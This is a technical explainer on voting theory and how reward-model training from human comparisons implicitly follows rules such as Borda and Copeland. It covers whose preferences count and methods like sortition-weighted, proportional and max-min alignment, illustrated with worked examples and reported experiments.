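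When the number of voters isn't a multiple of three, no such equal split exists, and other rules are possible from 11 voters upwards. Gendler's rule for 11 voters is easiest to picture with the voters numbered in order around a circle. If four of them rank yzx and the other seven rank xyz or zxy, Borda puts y one point ahead of x. Gendler's rule also puts y ahead, unless the four are voters 1, 3, 4 and 8 or a rotation of that set around the circle. In those 11 cases, out of 330 possible sets of four, it puts x ahead of y. The rule makes the corresponding exceptions for y against z and z against x, and otherwise follows Borda.

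The reversals never create a cycle. In a cycle of x over y, y over z and z over x, at most four voters could hold each of the three rankings, so the 11 voters would have to split into 4, 4 and 3. Both sets of four would have to be special, which is impossible because any two special sets share a member and nobody can hold two rankings. A cycle in the other direction would need at least four voters for each ranking, or 12 in all, and there are only 11.

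This rule departs from Borda only when the scores differ by a single point. Gendler shows that for any larger Borda margin, every rule that also satisfies positive responsiveness agrees with Borda or declares a tie in at least 5/(3√3), or about 96%, of the comparisons with that margin, up to an error that shrinks as the electorate grows. Gendler conjectures that such a rule never contradicts Borda at these margins.

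These results hold only if every ranking comes from the same cycle, which is a severe restriction. They also don't apply to groups with 40, 35 and 25 votes if the rule actually treats the three differently, because any exchange of ballots among them could then change a result.

### Adding up utilities

Borda also determines how one person's preferences compare with another's. Maskin points out that a voter who puts x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who put y one place above x, although none of his conditions mentions such comparisons. Another approach measures the strength of preferences directly with a number, called utility. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if the result must stay the same whenever one person's utility scale gets a new zero or a new unit. Using utilities to avoid that conclusion therefore requires them to be comparable between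 people.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding utilities up. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each option. If a group prefers x to y and y to z, and is indifferent between y for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of x and a 30% chance of z, its utilities can be set at 1 for x, 0.7 for y and 0 for z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of such a utility.

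Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each group and of the collective satisfy these axioms, and that the collective is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the groups are. It follows that the collective utility W is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities plus a constant, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c. If the collective also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one group does and no group prefers the other, all the weights can be positive.

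The indifference assumption implies that W depends only on the groups' expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each group the average of its two expected utilities and gives the collective the average of its two values of W. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum.

The sizes of a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the units of utility, so they can't be read as numbers of votes. Suppose A's utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, B's is 0 for x and 1 for y, and W is 2u₁ + u₂. A seems to count twice as much as B. Multiplying A's utilities by 10 leaves A's preferences over lotteries unchanged, but A's weight must then fall to 0.2 to keep the collective preferences the same. A now seems to count a fifth as much as B, although no decision has changed. The theorem also concerns a single set of preferences, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when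 people's preferences change.

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the theorem is not an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe choices under risk. If one person would give up a 90% chance of x to get y, and another would give up only a 50% chance, the first may simply be more cautious. Maskin similarly writes that using attitudes to risk for decisions that involve no risk is of "dubious moral relevance".

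Harsanyi believed that these utilities do measure how much people care, and that people can compare them by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes. He had also argued in 1953 that an impartial observer would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore maximise average utility. This argument gives every person a weight of one, so a group of 16 million counts 16 times as much as a group of one million with the same average stake. But the observer must already have a single scale for comparing A's life with B's, because an equal chance of living either life doesn't provide one.

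## Which voting rule is hidden in training AI on human comparisons, and whose votes count more?

Harsanyi's impartial observer needs a single scale for comparing lives that different people value differently. Developers of AI chatbots build a similar scale when they train a model on human judgments, because they combine many people's opinions into one score for each possible response. The judgments are usually comparisons between two responses, so the results on voting apply to them. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this training follows a specific voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

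### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that already writes fluent text, and it has three steps.

In the first step, annotators read a prompt and two responses, and choose the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach is appealing because people find it much easier to recognise good behaviour than to write down rules for it.

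In the second step, the developer trains a reward model, which gives every response a number, its reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually make one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single score instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model connects these scores to the annotators' choices. If responses i and j have rewards r(i) and r(j), the probability that an annotator prefers i is

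P(i over j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)).

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible by adjusting the rewards to minimise the total loss. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 2.13 for a lead of −2.

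In the third step, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training maximises the average reward minus KL/β, where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. Without the penalty, the model would always produce the response with the highest reward. The ideal result under the penalty is that each response's probability equals its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

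### Why the rewards follow the Borda rule

Suppose the groups from the first example compare three responses to one prompt, x, y and z. Group A supplies 40% of the comparisons and ranks the responses x, y, z; B supplies 35% and ranks them y, z, x; and C supplies 25% and ranks them z, x, y. Bradley-Terry training gives x a reward of 0.07, y 0.13 and z −0.20, so y comes first, as it did under the Borda rule.

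| Comparison | Share of annotators' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 65% | 48% |
| y over z | 75% | 58% |
| z over x | 60% | 43% |

The majorities form a cycle (x beats y, y beats z and z beats x), which no set of scores can reproduce. In all three comparisons, the predicted win rate for the majority's choice is 17 percentage points too low, but these errors cancel out in each response's average. Response y wins 35% of its comparisons with x and 75% of those with z, an average of 55%. The predictions for y are 52% and 58%, which also average 55%.

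The averages match because of how training minimises the loss. A slight increase in y's reward changes the loss in proportion to y's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so adjusting the reward can reduce the loss whenever the two differ. At the minimum, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent (counting a comparison with itself as a tie), so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. This is the Borda order, because Borda scores can be calculated by adding up pairwise votes.

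Ernst Zermelo published the equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can score each response independently of the others. If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward would be infinite, so they add a small penalty for large rewards, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

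They also tested the theorem on simulated data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its number. An option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value was still its number. An option at 0.9 wins about 50% of its comparisons and one at 0.79 wins about 89%, although the option at 0.9 is worth more on average. The learned rewards closely followed the win rates, not the average values.

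Borda therefore ranks divisive responses below ones that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring compromise, and cite the classic criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The third step of RLHF can turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in how often the model produces a response. Although 65% of the annotators' choices favour response x over response y, y's reward is 0.07 higher. If the starting model produces both equally often, the trained model produces y about twice as often as x when β is 10, and about 29 times as often when β is 50.

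### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Suppose group 1 ranks three responses a, b, c and supplies 60% of the comparisons, while group 2 ranks them b, c, a and supplies 40%.

| Response | Average win rate, all labels | Average win rate, majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 100% |
| b | 70% | 50% |
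| c | 20% | 0% |

With all the labels, b comes first, because a majority isn't always enough to win under Borda. If the developer first replaces each set of labels with its majority verdict, a wins every comparison. Training still ranks responses by their average win rate, but each pair now counts as a complete win or loss, so the ranking depends only on how many pairs each response wins, which is the Copeland rule. Discarding the minority's labels as noise changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, and in this example it makes group 1 a dictator.

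The same thing happens, less deliberately, if each pair gets only one label, because that label is automatically the majority label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and others that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single annotator labels each comparison. But one label is weak evidence of what most annotators would have chosen.

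A developer can also change the rule by changing the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) study losses intended to reproduce either Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes.

### Where the weights come from

The Bradley-Terry loss weights every comparison equally, so a group of annotators has a weight equal to its share of the comparisons, even if nobody assigns one. That share depends on whom the developer recruits and how much work each person does.

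In the last example, 60% of the comparisons are not enough for a to win under Borda. Group 1's share, s, has to be more than two thirds, the threshold for any group to dictate the result when there are three options. Group 1 can pass that threshold with less than two thirds of the people. If it has 40 annotators who each label 40 pairs, and group 2 has 60 who each label 10, group 1 supplies 73% of the comparisons with 40% of the people, and a wins.

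The result also depends on how often each response is compared. So far, annotators have compared a, b and c equally often. Suppose the developer instead draws both responses in each comparison at random, and a fraction d of the draws are c. Against opponents other than c, a's average win rate is s − 1/2 higher than b's. Against c, a's win rate is 1 − s lower than b's, because b always beats c, while a beats c only in group 1's labels. Overall, a has a higher win rate than b only if s is greater than (1 + d)/2. For a to win, group 1 needs 55% of the comparisons if c makes up a tenth of the draws, two thirds if it makes up a third, and 90% if it makes up four fifths. More comparisons with c therefore help group 2, even though neither group ranks c first.

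If the majorities form a cycle, leaving out some comparisons can decide the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses Condorcet's paradox to show that the learned reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. With the 40, 35 and 25% shares, x comes first if the dataset has no comparisons between x and z, y comes first if it has none between x and y, and z comes first if it has none between y and z.

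Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The reward model receives a prompt and a response but not the annotator's identity, so it can't learn that a response suits one group and harms another. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the American government gives to low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the minority who need the grants to afford college.

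The criteria annotators apply can also be hidden context. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

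| Comparisons used for training | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful response scores higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two criteria act like two groups of voters, and the size of each half is that group's weight. The experiment used only one mixture, so it doesn't show how the results would change with other weights.

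Hidden context can be detected in the data, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide if annotators judge the response by different standards. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the labels concerned helpfulness, 77% when they concerned harmlessness, and only 53% when the dataset combined both. Judging each response by the low end of its range reduced the 25.1% in the table to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method can show that annotators' standards differ, but not which standard should count for more.

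### Who the annotators are

The group that supplies the comparisons can be very small. OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

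Researchers can study how groups differ only if the dataset records who gave each label. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and others published in 2024, links the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries to information about their backgrounds. Halpern and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that people from different backgrounds and cultures have different views of how a model should behave. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses Machine Deliberation, another dataset that keeps each annotator's labels separate.

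A developer who recruits annotators from many countries still has to weight the countries, either by recruiting equal numbers from each or by recruiting in proportion to population. The designers of international councils face the same choice, but they state each member's weight openly in the council's rules.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write several versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding such near-duplicates, or clones, can change the rewards considerably, even though they contain almost no new information about what people want.

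Suppose group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons. Under Borda, response a narrowly wins with 140 points, to 130 for b and 30 for c. The developer then adds a reworded copy of c, which both groups rank right next to the original. Now b wins with 230 points to 210 for a. The two versions of c make up half the responses, where c alone made up a third, and this raises the share of comparisons that group 1 needs for response a to win from two thirds to 75%.

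Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted loss, in which a response counts less if others in the dataset are similar to it. Software turns each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight of a response is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

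In one example, responses sit at three corners of a square, with weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If a fourth response is added very close to the third, those two have a combined weight of 42%, and the others have 34% and 24%. Exact copies would share a single weight. In the example with groups 1 and 2, the two copies of c would therefore count as one response, and a would win again.

The proof that this works assumes that annotators give similar rewards to similar responses, and that the dataset has enough comparisons between every pair of responses to show how often each one wins. The second assumption is unrealistic for chatbots, because developers often generate new responses for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses together, so that each group takes part in many comparisons. The result also depends on how one measures similarity. The software may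 classify two answers that differ only by the word "not" as duplicates, although they have opposite meanings.

In a case study, Procaccia and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art came first after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted loss, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the average rewards. The study shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but as they acknowledge, it can't show how common the problem is in practice because it used a single prompt and simulated annotators.

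### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda satisfies unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score. But the proof that Bradley-Terry training follows Borda assumes that each response can have any reward. A real reward model has to calculate rewards from a response's features so that it can also score responses nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can violate unanimity.

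They consider linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. In a similar example, the features are detail and accuracy, measured from an arbitrary zero. Two thirds of the annotators value an answer by its detail plus twice its accuracy. The other third want short answers and don't care about accuracy. All the annotators compare every pair of answers.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Learned reward |
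|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the larger group because c′ is more accurate and the smaller group because it is shorter. But Bradley-Terry training gives detail a weight of 0.33 and accuracy a weight of 0.21, so c′ gets the lower reward.

These weights come mainly from the five comparisons on which the groups disagree. Ranking c′ above c would require more weight on accuracy than on detail. That would worsen the predictions for the other pairs and hardly improve the one for c and c′, because they are almost the same. If c′ differed from c by 0.1 on each feature instead of 0.01, the unanimous comparison would affect the weights more. They would be about 0.09 and 0.64, and c′ would correctly rank above c.

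Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible for every loss that meets mild conditions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss must be convex, meaning its slope never decreases, and some reward lead must have a lower loss than a tie. They assume the features are fixed, each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of those features, and the annotators rank all the responses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say it can be corrected and the theorem still holds.

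The theorem shows that some set of responses and annotators leads to a reversal, not that reversals are common. Developers also often train the features along with the final layer, which makes the reward model more flexible. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters.

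They also find that linear rewards do respect unanimity if the differences between the compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, so that no type of comparison dominates the training. Real data won't fit these conditions exactly, but the result gives developers a reason to balance the comparisons they collect. Even with balanced data, the rewards may not follow the majorities when these form a consistent ranking.

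Another option is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed a variant of Copeland that builds its ranking from the top and never puts a response above one that everyone prefers to it. It also follows the majorities whenever a linear reward can reproduce their ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's reward depart from the weighted sum and look for the smallest departures that satisfy both conditions. These departures aren't available for new responses, so they also developed a linear reward that breaks the conditions as rarely as possible. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, it had 16% fewer violations than a linear reward trained with Bradley-Terry.

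Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, which limits the practical importance of these results. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more if the voters are principles instead of people. Some developers write a short list of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and label comparisons according to each one. With only a few principles, one response will often be better on all of them, and a reward model that ranks it lower is then clearly wrong.

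### Are preferences the right input?

All these results are about combining people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), a philosophical paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, rejects this starting point. It argues that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind them. An annotator may reject a response because it is false, rude or too long, and the label is the same in each case. The paper also argues that people may have no single scale on which to weigh one value against another. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

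For example, if most annotators of a medical chatbot prefer reassuring answers, RLHF rewards reassurance even when a patient should see a doctor. Reweighting the annotators can't fix this if they all prefer reassurance. A standard for medical advice could require the chatbot to warn the patient to see a doctor, regardless of how many people would rather not read that.

One can reply that the people who negotiate the standards will disagree too, so they also need a way to combine their views. Halpern and colleagues make this point about written constitutions for AI models, where choosing the principles already involves combining preferences, and someone still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. If the principles are then used to label comparisons for a reward model, each one counts as a voter, with a weight that depends on how many comparisons it is used to label.

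The reply shows that standards don't remove the aggregation problem, but it doesn't show that annotators' immediate preferences are the right thing to aggregate. People who negotiate have to give reasons, and they can agree to exclude some preferences, such as a preference for comforting falsehoods, before anyone counts votes. They can also separate questions of fact from questions of taste, whereas a single label for the better response combines the two.

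## What happens when AI developers set the groups' weights deliberately?

If nobody chooses the weights, each group of annotators has a weight proportional to the number of comparisons it supplies. Developers can instead match the weights to a population, calculate them from the annotators' answers, base them on which group is worst off, or let the people whom the system affects choose them.

### Matching the annotators to a population

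Citizens' assemblies select their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses the same method to weight annotators. Suppose 100 annotators hold the three rankings from the original example, with 40 in group A (x, y, z), 35 in B (y, z, x) and 25 in C (z, x, y). In the population, however, A makes up 30%, B 25% and C 45%. A panel of 20 that matches the population has 6 members from A, 5 from B and 9 from C. Each annotator in C therefore has a 36% chance of selection, compared with 15% in A and 14% in B.

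A developer can draw one such panel and train only on its members' comparisons, which Sana and colleagues call a hard panel. A soft panel keeps all the annotators but weights each one by their chance of selection. Training then minimises

(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ) / k,

where p₁ is the first annotator's chance of selection, L₁ is that annotator's average loss per comparison, and k is the size of the panel. In the example, C's weight rises from 25% to 45%. The Borda winner changes from y to z, which now gets 115 points to 105 for x and 80 for y.

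Because each L is an average, labelling more pairs doesn't give an annotator more weight. In the earlier example, 40 busy annotators out of 100 supplied 73% of the comparisons. Their combined weight would fall to 40% if all the annotators had the same chance of selection. Annotators' labels also count separately instead of as a bloc, so the square-root weights of two-tier voting are unnecessary.

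Sana and colleagues tested both panels on PRISM, the dataset that records annotators' backgrounds. Their target population was American adults, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. The researchers trained Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. The "lead" in the loss is how much training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

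The test used a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle. Five differently trained models answered each question, and GPT-5.2 ranked their answers five times. The scores below are average Borda points per ranking, from 0 to 4.

| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Score at 1B | Score at 3B | Score at 8B |
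|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All annotators, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order is the same for all three model sizes. For the largest model, five other methods of combining the rankings, including Copeland and Kemeny, also produce this order. With 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's answer beat the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time, but the soft panel's beat it only 52.0% of the time. The soft panel's lead over unweighted training grew with model size, from 0.038 points to 0.076.

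Better representation can't by itself explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one, because the hard panel's loss, averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, equals the soft panel's loss. The particular panel may have been a lucky draw, or training may have benefited from a smaller dataset. All the models received the same number of updates, so training went through the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the models for the two small datasets with fewer updates, and the order stayed the same, but training still went through the hard panel's comparisons about 12 times. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on 145 annotators chosen at random, which would help to separate these explanations.

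The 52% for the soft panel is better evidence about weighting, because both models learned from the same comparisons. But the soft panel changed two things at once, since it also stopped busy annotators from counting more. The whole test relies on one AI judge. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, while the others matched American quotas but lived in Britain and elsewhere. Each quota covers only one characteristic, so a panel can have the right number of women and of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

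### Proportional influence without group labels

Most datasets don't record annotators' backgrounds, and people with the same background often disagree. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore define a group as everyone with the same favourite response, and try to infer the groups' sizes from the comparisons.

The main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the model to produce each group's favourite with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population, where α is above zero and at most 1. A second axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their first choice, satisfies both axioms perfectly, with α = 1.

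But pairwise comparisons don't always show how many people rank each option first. If half the annotators rank x, y, z and half rank z, y, x, every comparison splits 50–50. Every comparison also splits 50–50 if half rank y, x, z and half rank z, x, y, although x is now nobody's favourite. With three options, every method must give some option a probability of at most 1/3, and that option could be the favourite of half the population. No method can therefore guarantee an α above 2/3 for every profile. For m options, the limit is 2/m.

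Kim and colleagues do the best they can with an upper bound. Everyone whose favourite is x chooses it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed x's lowest win rate against any other option. If u(x) is this lowest win rate, the model should produce x with probability

u(x) / (the sum of u over all the options).

In the original example, x wins 65% of its comparisons with y and 40% of those with z, so u(x), its lowest win rate, is 40%. The lowest win rates of y and z are 35% and 25%. The three rates add up to 100%, so the model produces x, y and z with probabilities equal to the groups' shares, even though the majorities form a cycle and the method has no information about who belongs to which group. When two equal groups rank the options in opposite orders, each option has a lowest win rate of 50% and gets a probability of a third.

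This rule conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, because choosing the same response every time leaves no probability for anyone else's favourite. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each u by e^(su), where a larger s favours the options with the highest u. In the example, s = 10 changes the probabilities from 40, 35 and 25% to about 60, 32 and 8%.

They first tested the proportional method and RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and measured how often people would prefer each method's choice to a random film. RLHF's choice won 77.8% of the time, but its α was 0 because it never chose some people's favourite film. With s = 0, the proportional method's choice won 59.9% of the time, and its α was 0.49.

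They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and compared its answers with those from before training.

| Questions | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour, ten options | Proportional (s = 0) | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise in an answer | Proportional (s = 0) | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style of an answer | Proportional (s = 0) | 84.0% | 0.50 |
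| | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

On the colour questions, the worst-represented group still got less than a tenth of its share. The other differences are small, and all the annotators were simulated, so the experiments show that the method can run on a language model, but they don't yet show that it represents real people well.

Proportional influence also isn't always desirable. If 10% of annotators favour a dangerous answer about medication, the method makes the chatbot give that answer about 10% of the time. Proportionality suits questions on which every group's favourite answer is acceptable. The definition also uses only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second gets no credit.

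### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single pooled reward can represent groups with diverse preferences. Its method uses a separate reward model for each group and maximises

(the lowest of F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ) − β × KL,

where F₁ is the average reward that the first group's reward model gives the language model's responses, and β × KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, written here so that a larger β makes it stronger. The rule comes from egalitarian theories in social choice, which judge a society by how well its worst-off member does.

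*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min objective to fixed weights. A developer with fixed weights maximises w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ. An opponent who chose the weights to make this sum as small as possible would put all the weight on the group with the lowest reward. Max-min training maximises the sum against that opponent, so the training determines the weights and the developer doesn't have to supply them.

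Suppose each group in the original example gets a reward of 2 from its favourite response, 1 from its second choice and 0 from its last. Ignoring the penalty, the objectives so far lead to these results:

| Objective | Probability of x, y, z | Average reward for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with 40, 35 and 25% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1, 2, 0 |
| Proportional to favourites | 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.15, 0.95, 0.90 |
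| Max-min | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1, 1, 1 |

Max-min protects C, which gets nothing under the weighted sum. It would protect C equally if C had one vote in a million, so it matters a lot who decides what counts as a group. A few people with extreme preferences can shape the model's behaviour if the developer lists them as a separate group.

Max-min also depends on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which the comparisons don't determine. Subtracting 1 from all of C's rewards changes none of the Bradley-Terry predictions about C's choices. But C then seems worse off, so max-min produces z two thirds of the time, x one third of the time and y never. Harsanyi's weighted sum has a similar problem with units, but it doesn't depend on the zero points.

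Group-robust optimisation uses the groups' losses, so it doesn't need separate reward models. Ramesh and others proposed a version in 2024 that minimises the highest average loss among the groups. As *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains, training alternates between two steps. One step raises the weights of groups with high losses, adjusting for size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. The other changes the model to reduce the weighted loss.

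However, a high loss can mean that a group's labels are inconsistent, not that the model treats the group badly. If one group labels pairs by tossing a coin, its average loss is at least 0.69, and equals 0.69 only when every lead is zero. Any lead that the model learns from the other groups increases this loss. Minimising the highest loss would then prevent the model from learning anything. One remedy would be to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss possible for that group.

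*TPO* (October 2026) allows for errors in the groups' preferences and the prompts as well as the weights. For each comparison, it considers the worst case among label probabilities close to the observed ones. This adds a penalty to the loss, and the penalty can differ between groups. Limiting how far the weights can move would also give a compromise between fixed weights and max-min, because the worst-off group would gain weight without getting all of it.

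### Letting the people affected choose

In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and others tried a more direct approach with a service that delivers donated food. Their system, *WeBuildAI*, had to balance fairness and efficiency when deciding where each donation should go. Each participant built a model of their own views, which voted on every delivery for them. The participants also chose how much each stakeholder group's votes should count. With a weighted Borda count, for instance, such a system would choose the recipient x with the largest sum of w × b(x) over all voters, where w is a voter's weight and b(x) is the number of points that the voter's model gives x.

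Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. But choosing weights together also requires a rule for combining people's proposals, and whoever invites the participants still influences the weights. Suppose staff think they should have 60% of the votes and recipients think staff should have 20%. Averaging everyone's proposals gives staff 40% if both groups have the same number of participants, but 30% if there are three recipients for every member of staff.

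*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues more broadly that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Its example is the assignment of students to schools. A family can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to say that the district should improve the worst ones.

### Aggregating over effects on people

All these designs turn weights into changes in a model's parameters, and it is hard to tell from the parameters who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the effects on people first, then finding parameters that produce them.

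Suppose a food service regularly makes two kinds of decision, equally often, and each time has a first and a second option. Person A cares only about how needy the recipients are, and person B only about short journeys. In the first kind of decision, choosing the first option instead of the second benefits A by 3 and costs B 1. In the second kind, it benefits A by 1 and costs B 3. The model's impact is the average of

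(p − 1/2) × d

over all its decisions, where p is the probability that it chooses the first option and d lists the differences between the two options on each feature, here need and journey length. A person's gain is the impact on each feature multiplied by how much they value it, and added up. It measures how much better off they are than if the model tossed a coin.

| Behaviour | A's gain | B's gain |
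|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 1 | −1 |
| First option in the first kind, second option in the second kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the second option | −1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |

The developer maximises the weighted sum of the gains, w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ. The gains are a complicated function of the model's parameters but a simple linear function of its impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, and that each impact inside it corresponds to a single setting of the parameters (ignoring changes that affect no decision). Standard methods can therefore find the best impact, and the developer can then calculate the parameters that produce it.

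In the example, the compromise in the second row is best for any weight on A between 25% and 75%. At 80%, the best behaviour is always to choose the first option, which harms B. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor of 0 on B's gain. The model then chooses the first option in only a third of decisions of the second kind, which gives A a gain of 0.67 and B a gain of 0. This has the same effect as keeping A's weight at 0.8 and raising B's from 0.2 to about 0.27. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every floor works like extra weight for the people it protects, and that the highest floor everyone can have gives the max-min result. In the example, this is a gain of 0.5 for each person.

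The example also shows that proportional influence can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. If the model follows A half the time and B half the time, each option comes up half the time, so neither person gains anything. The compromise would give both 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF on pooled labels has the same average impact as following a randomly chosen annotator, if annotators label consistently and each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every decision. They assume that the model chooses with the probabilities it learned, without further training towards high rewards, and that it faces the same mix of decisions in use as in training.

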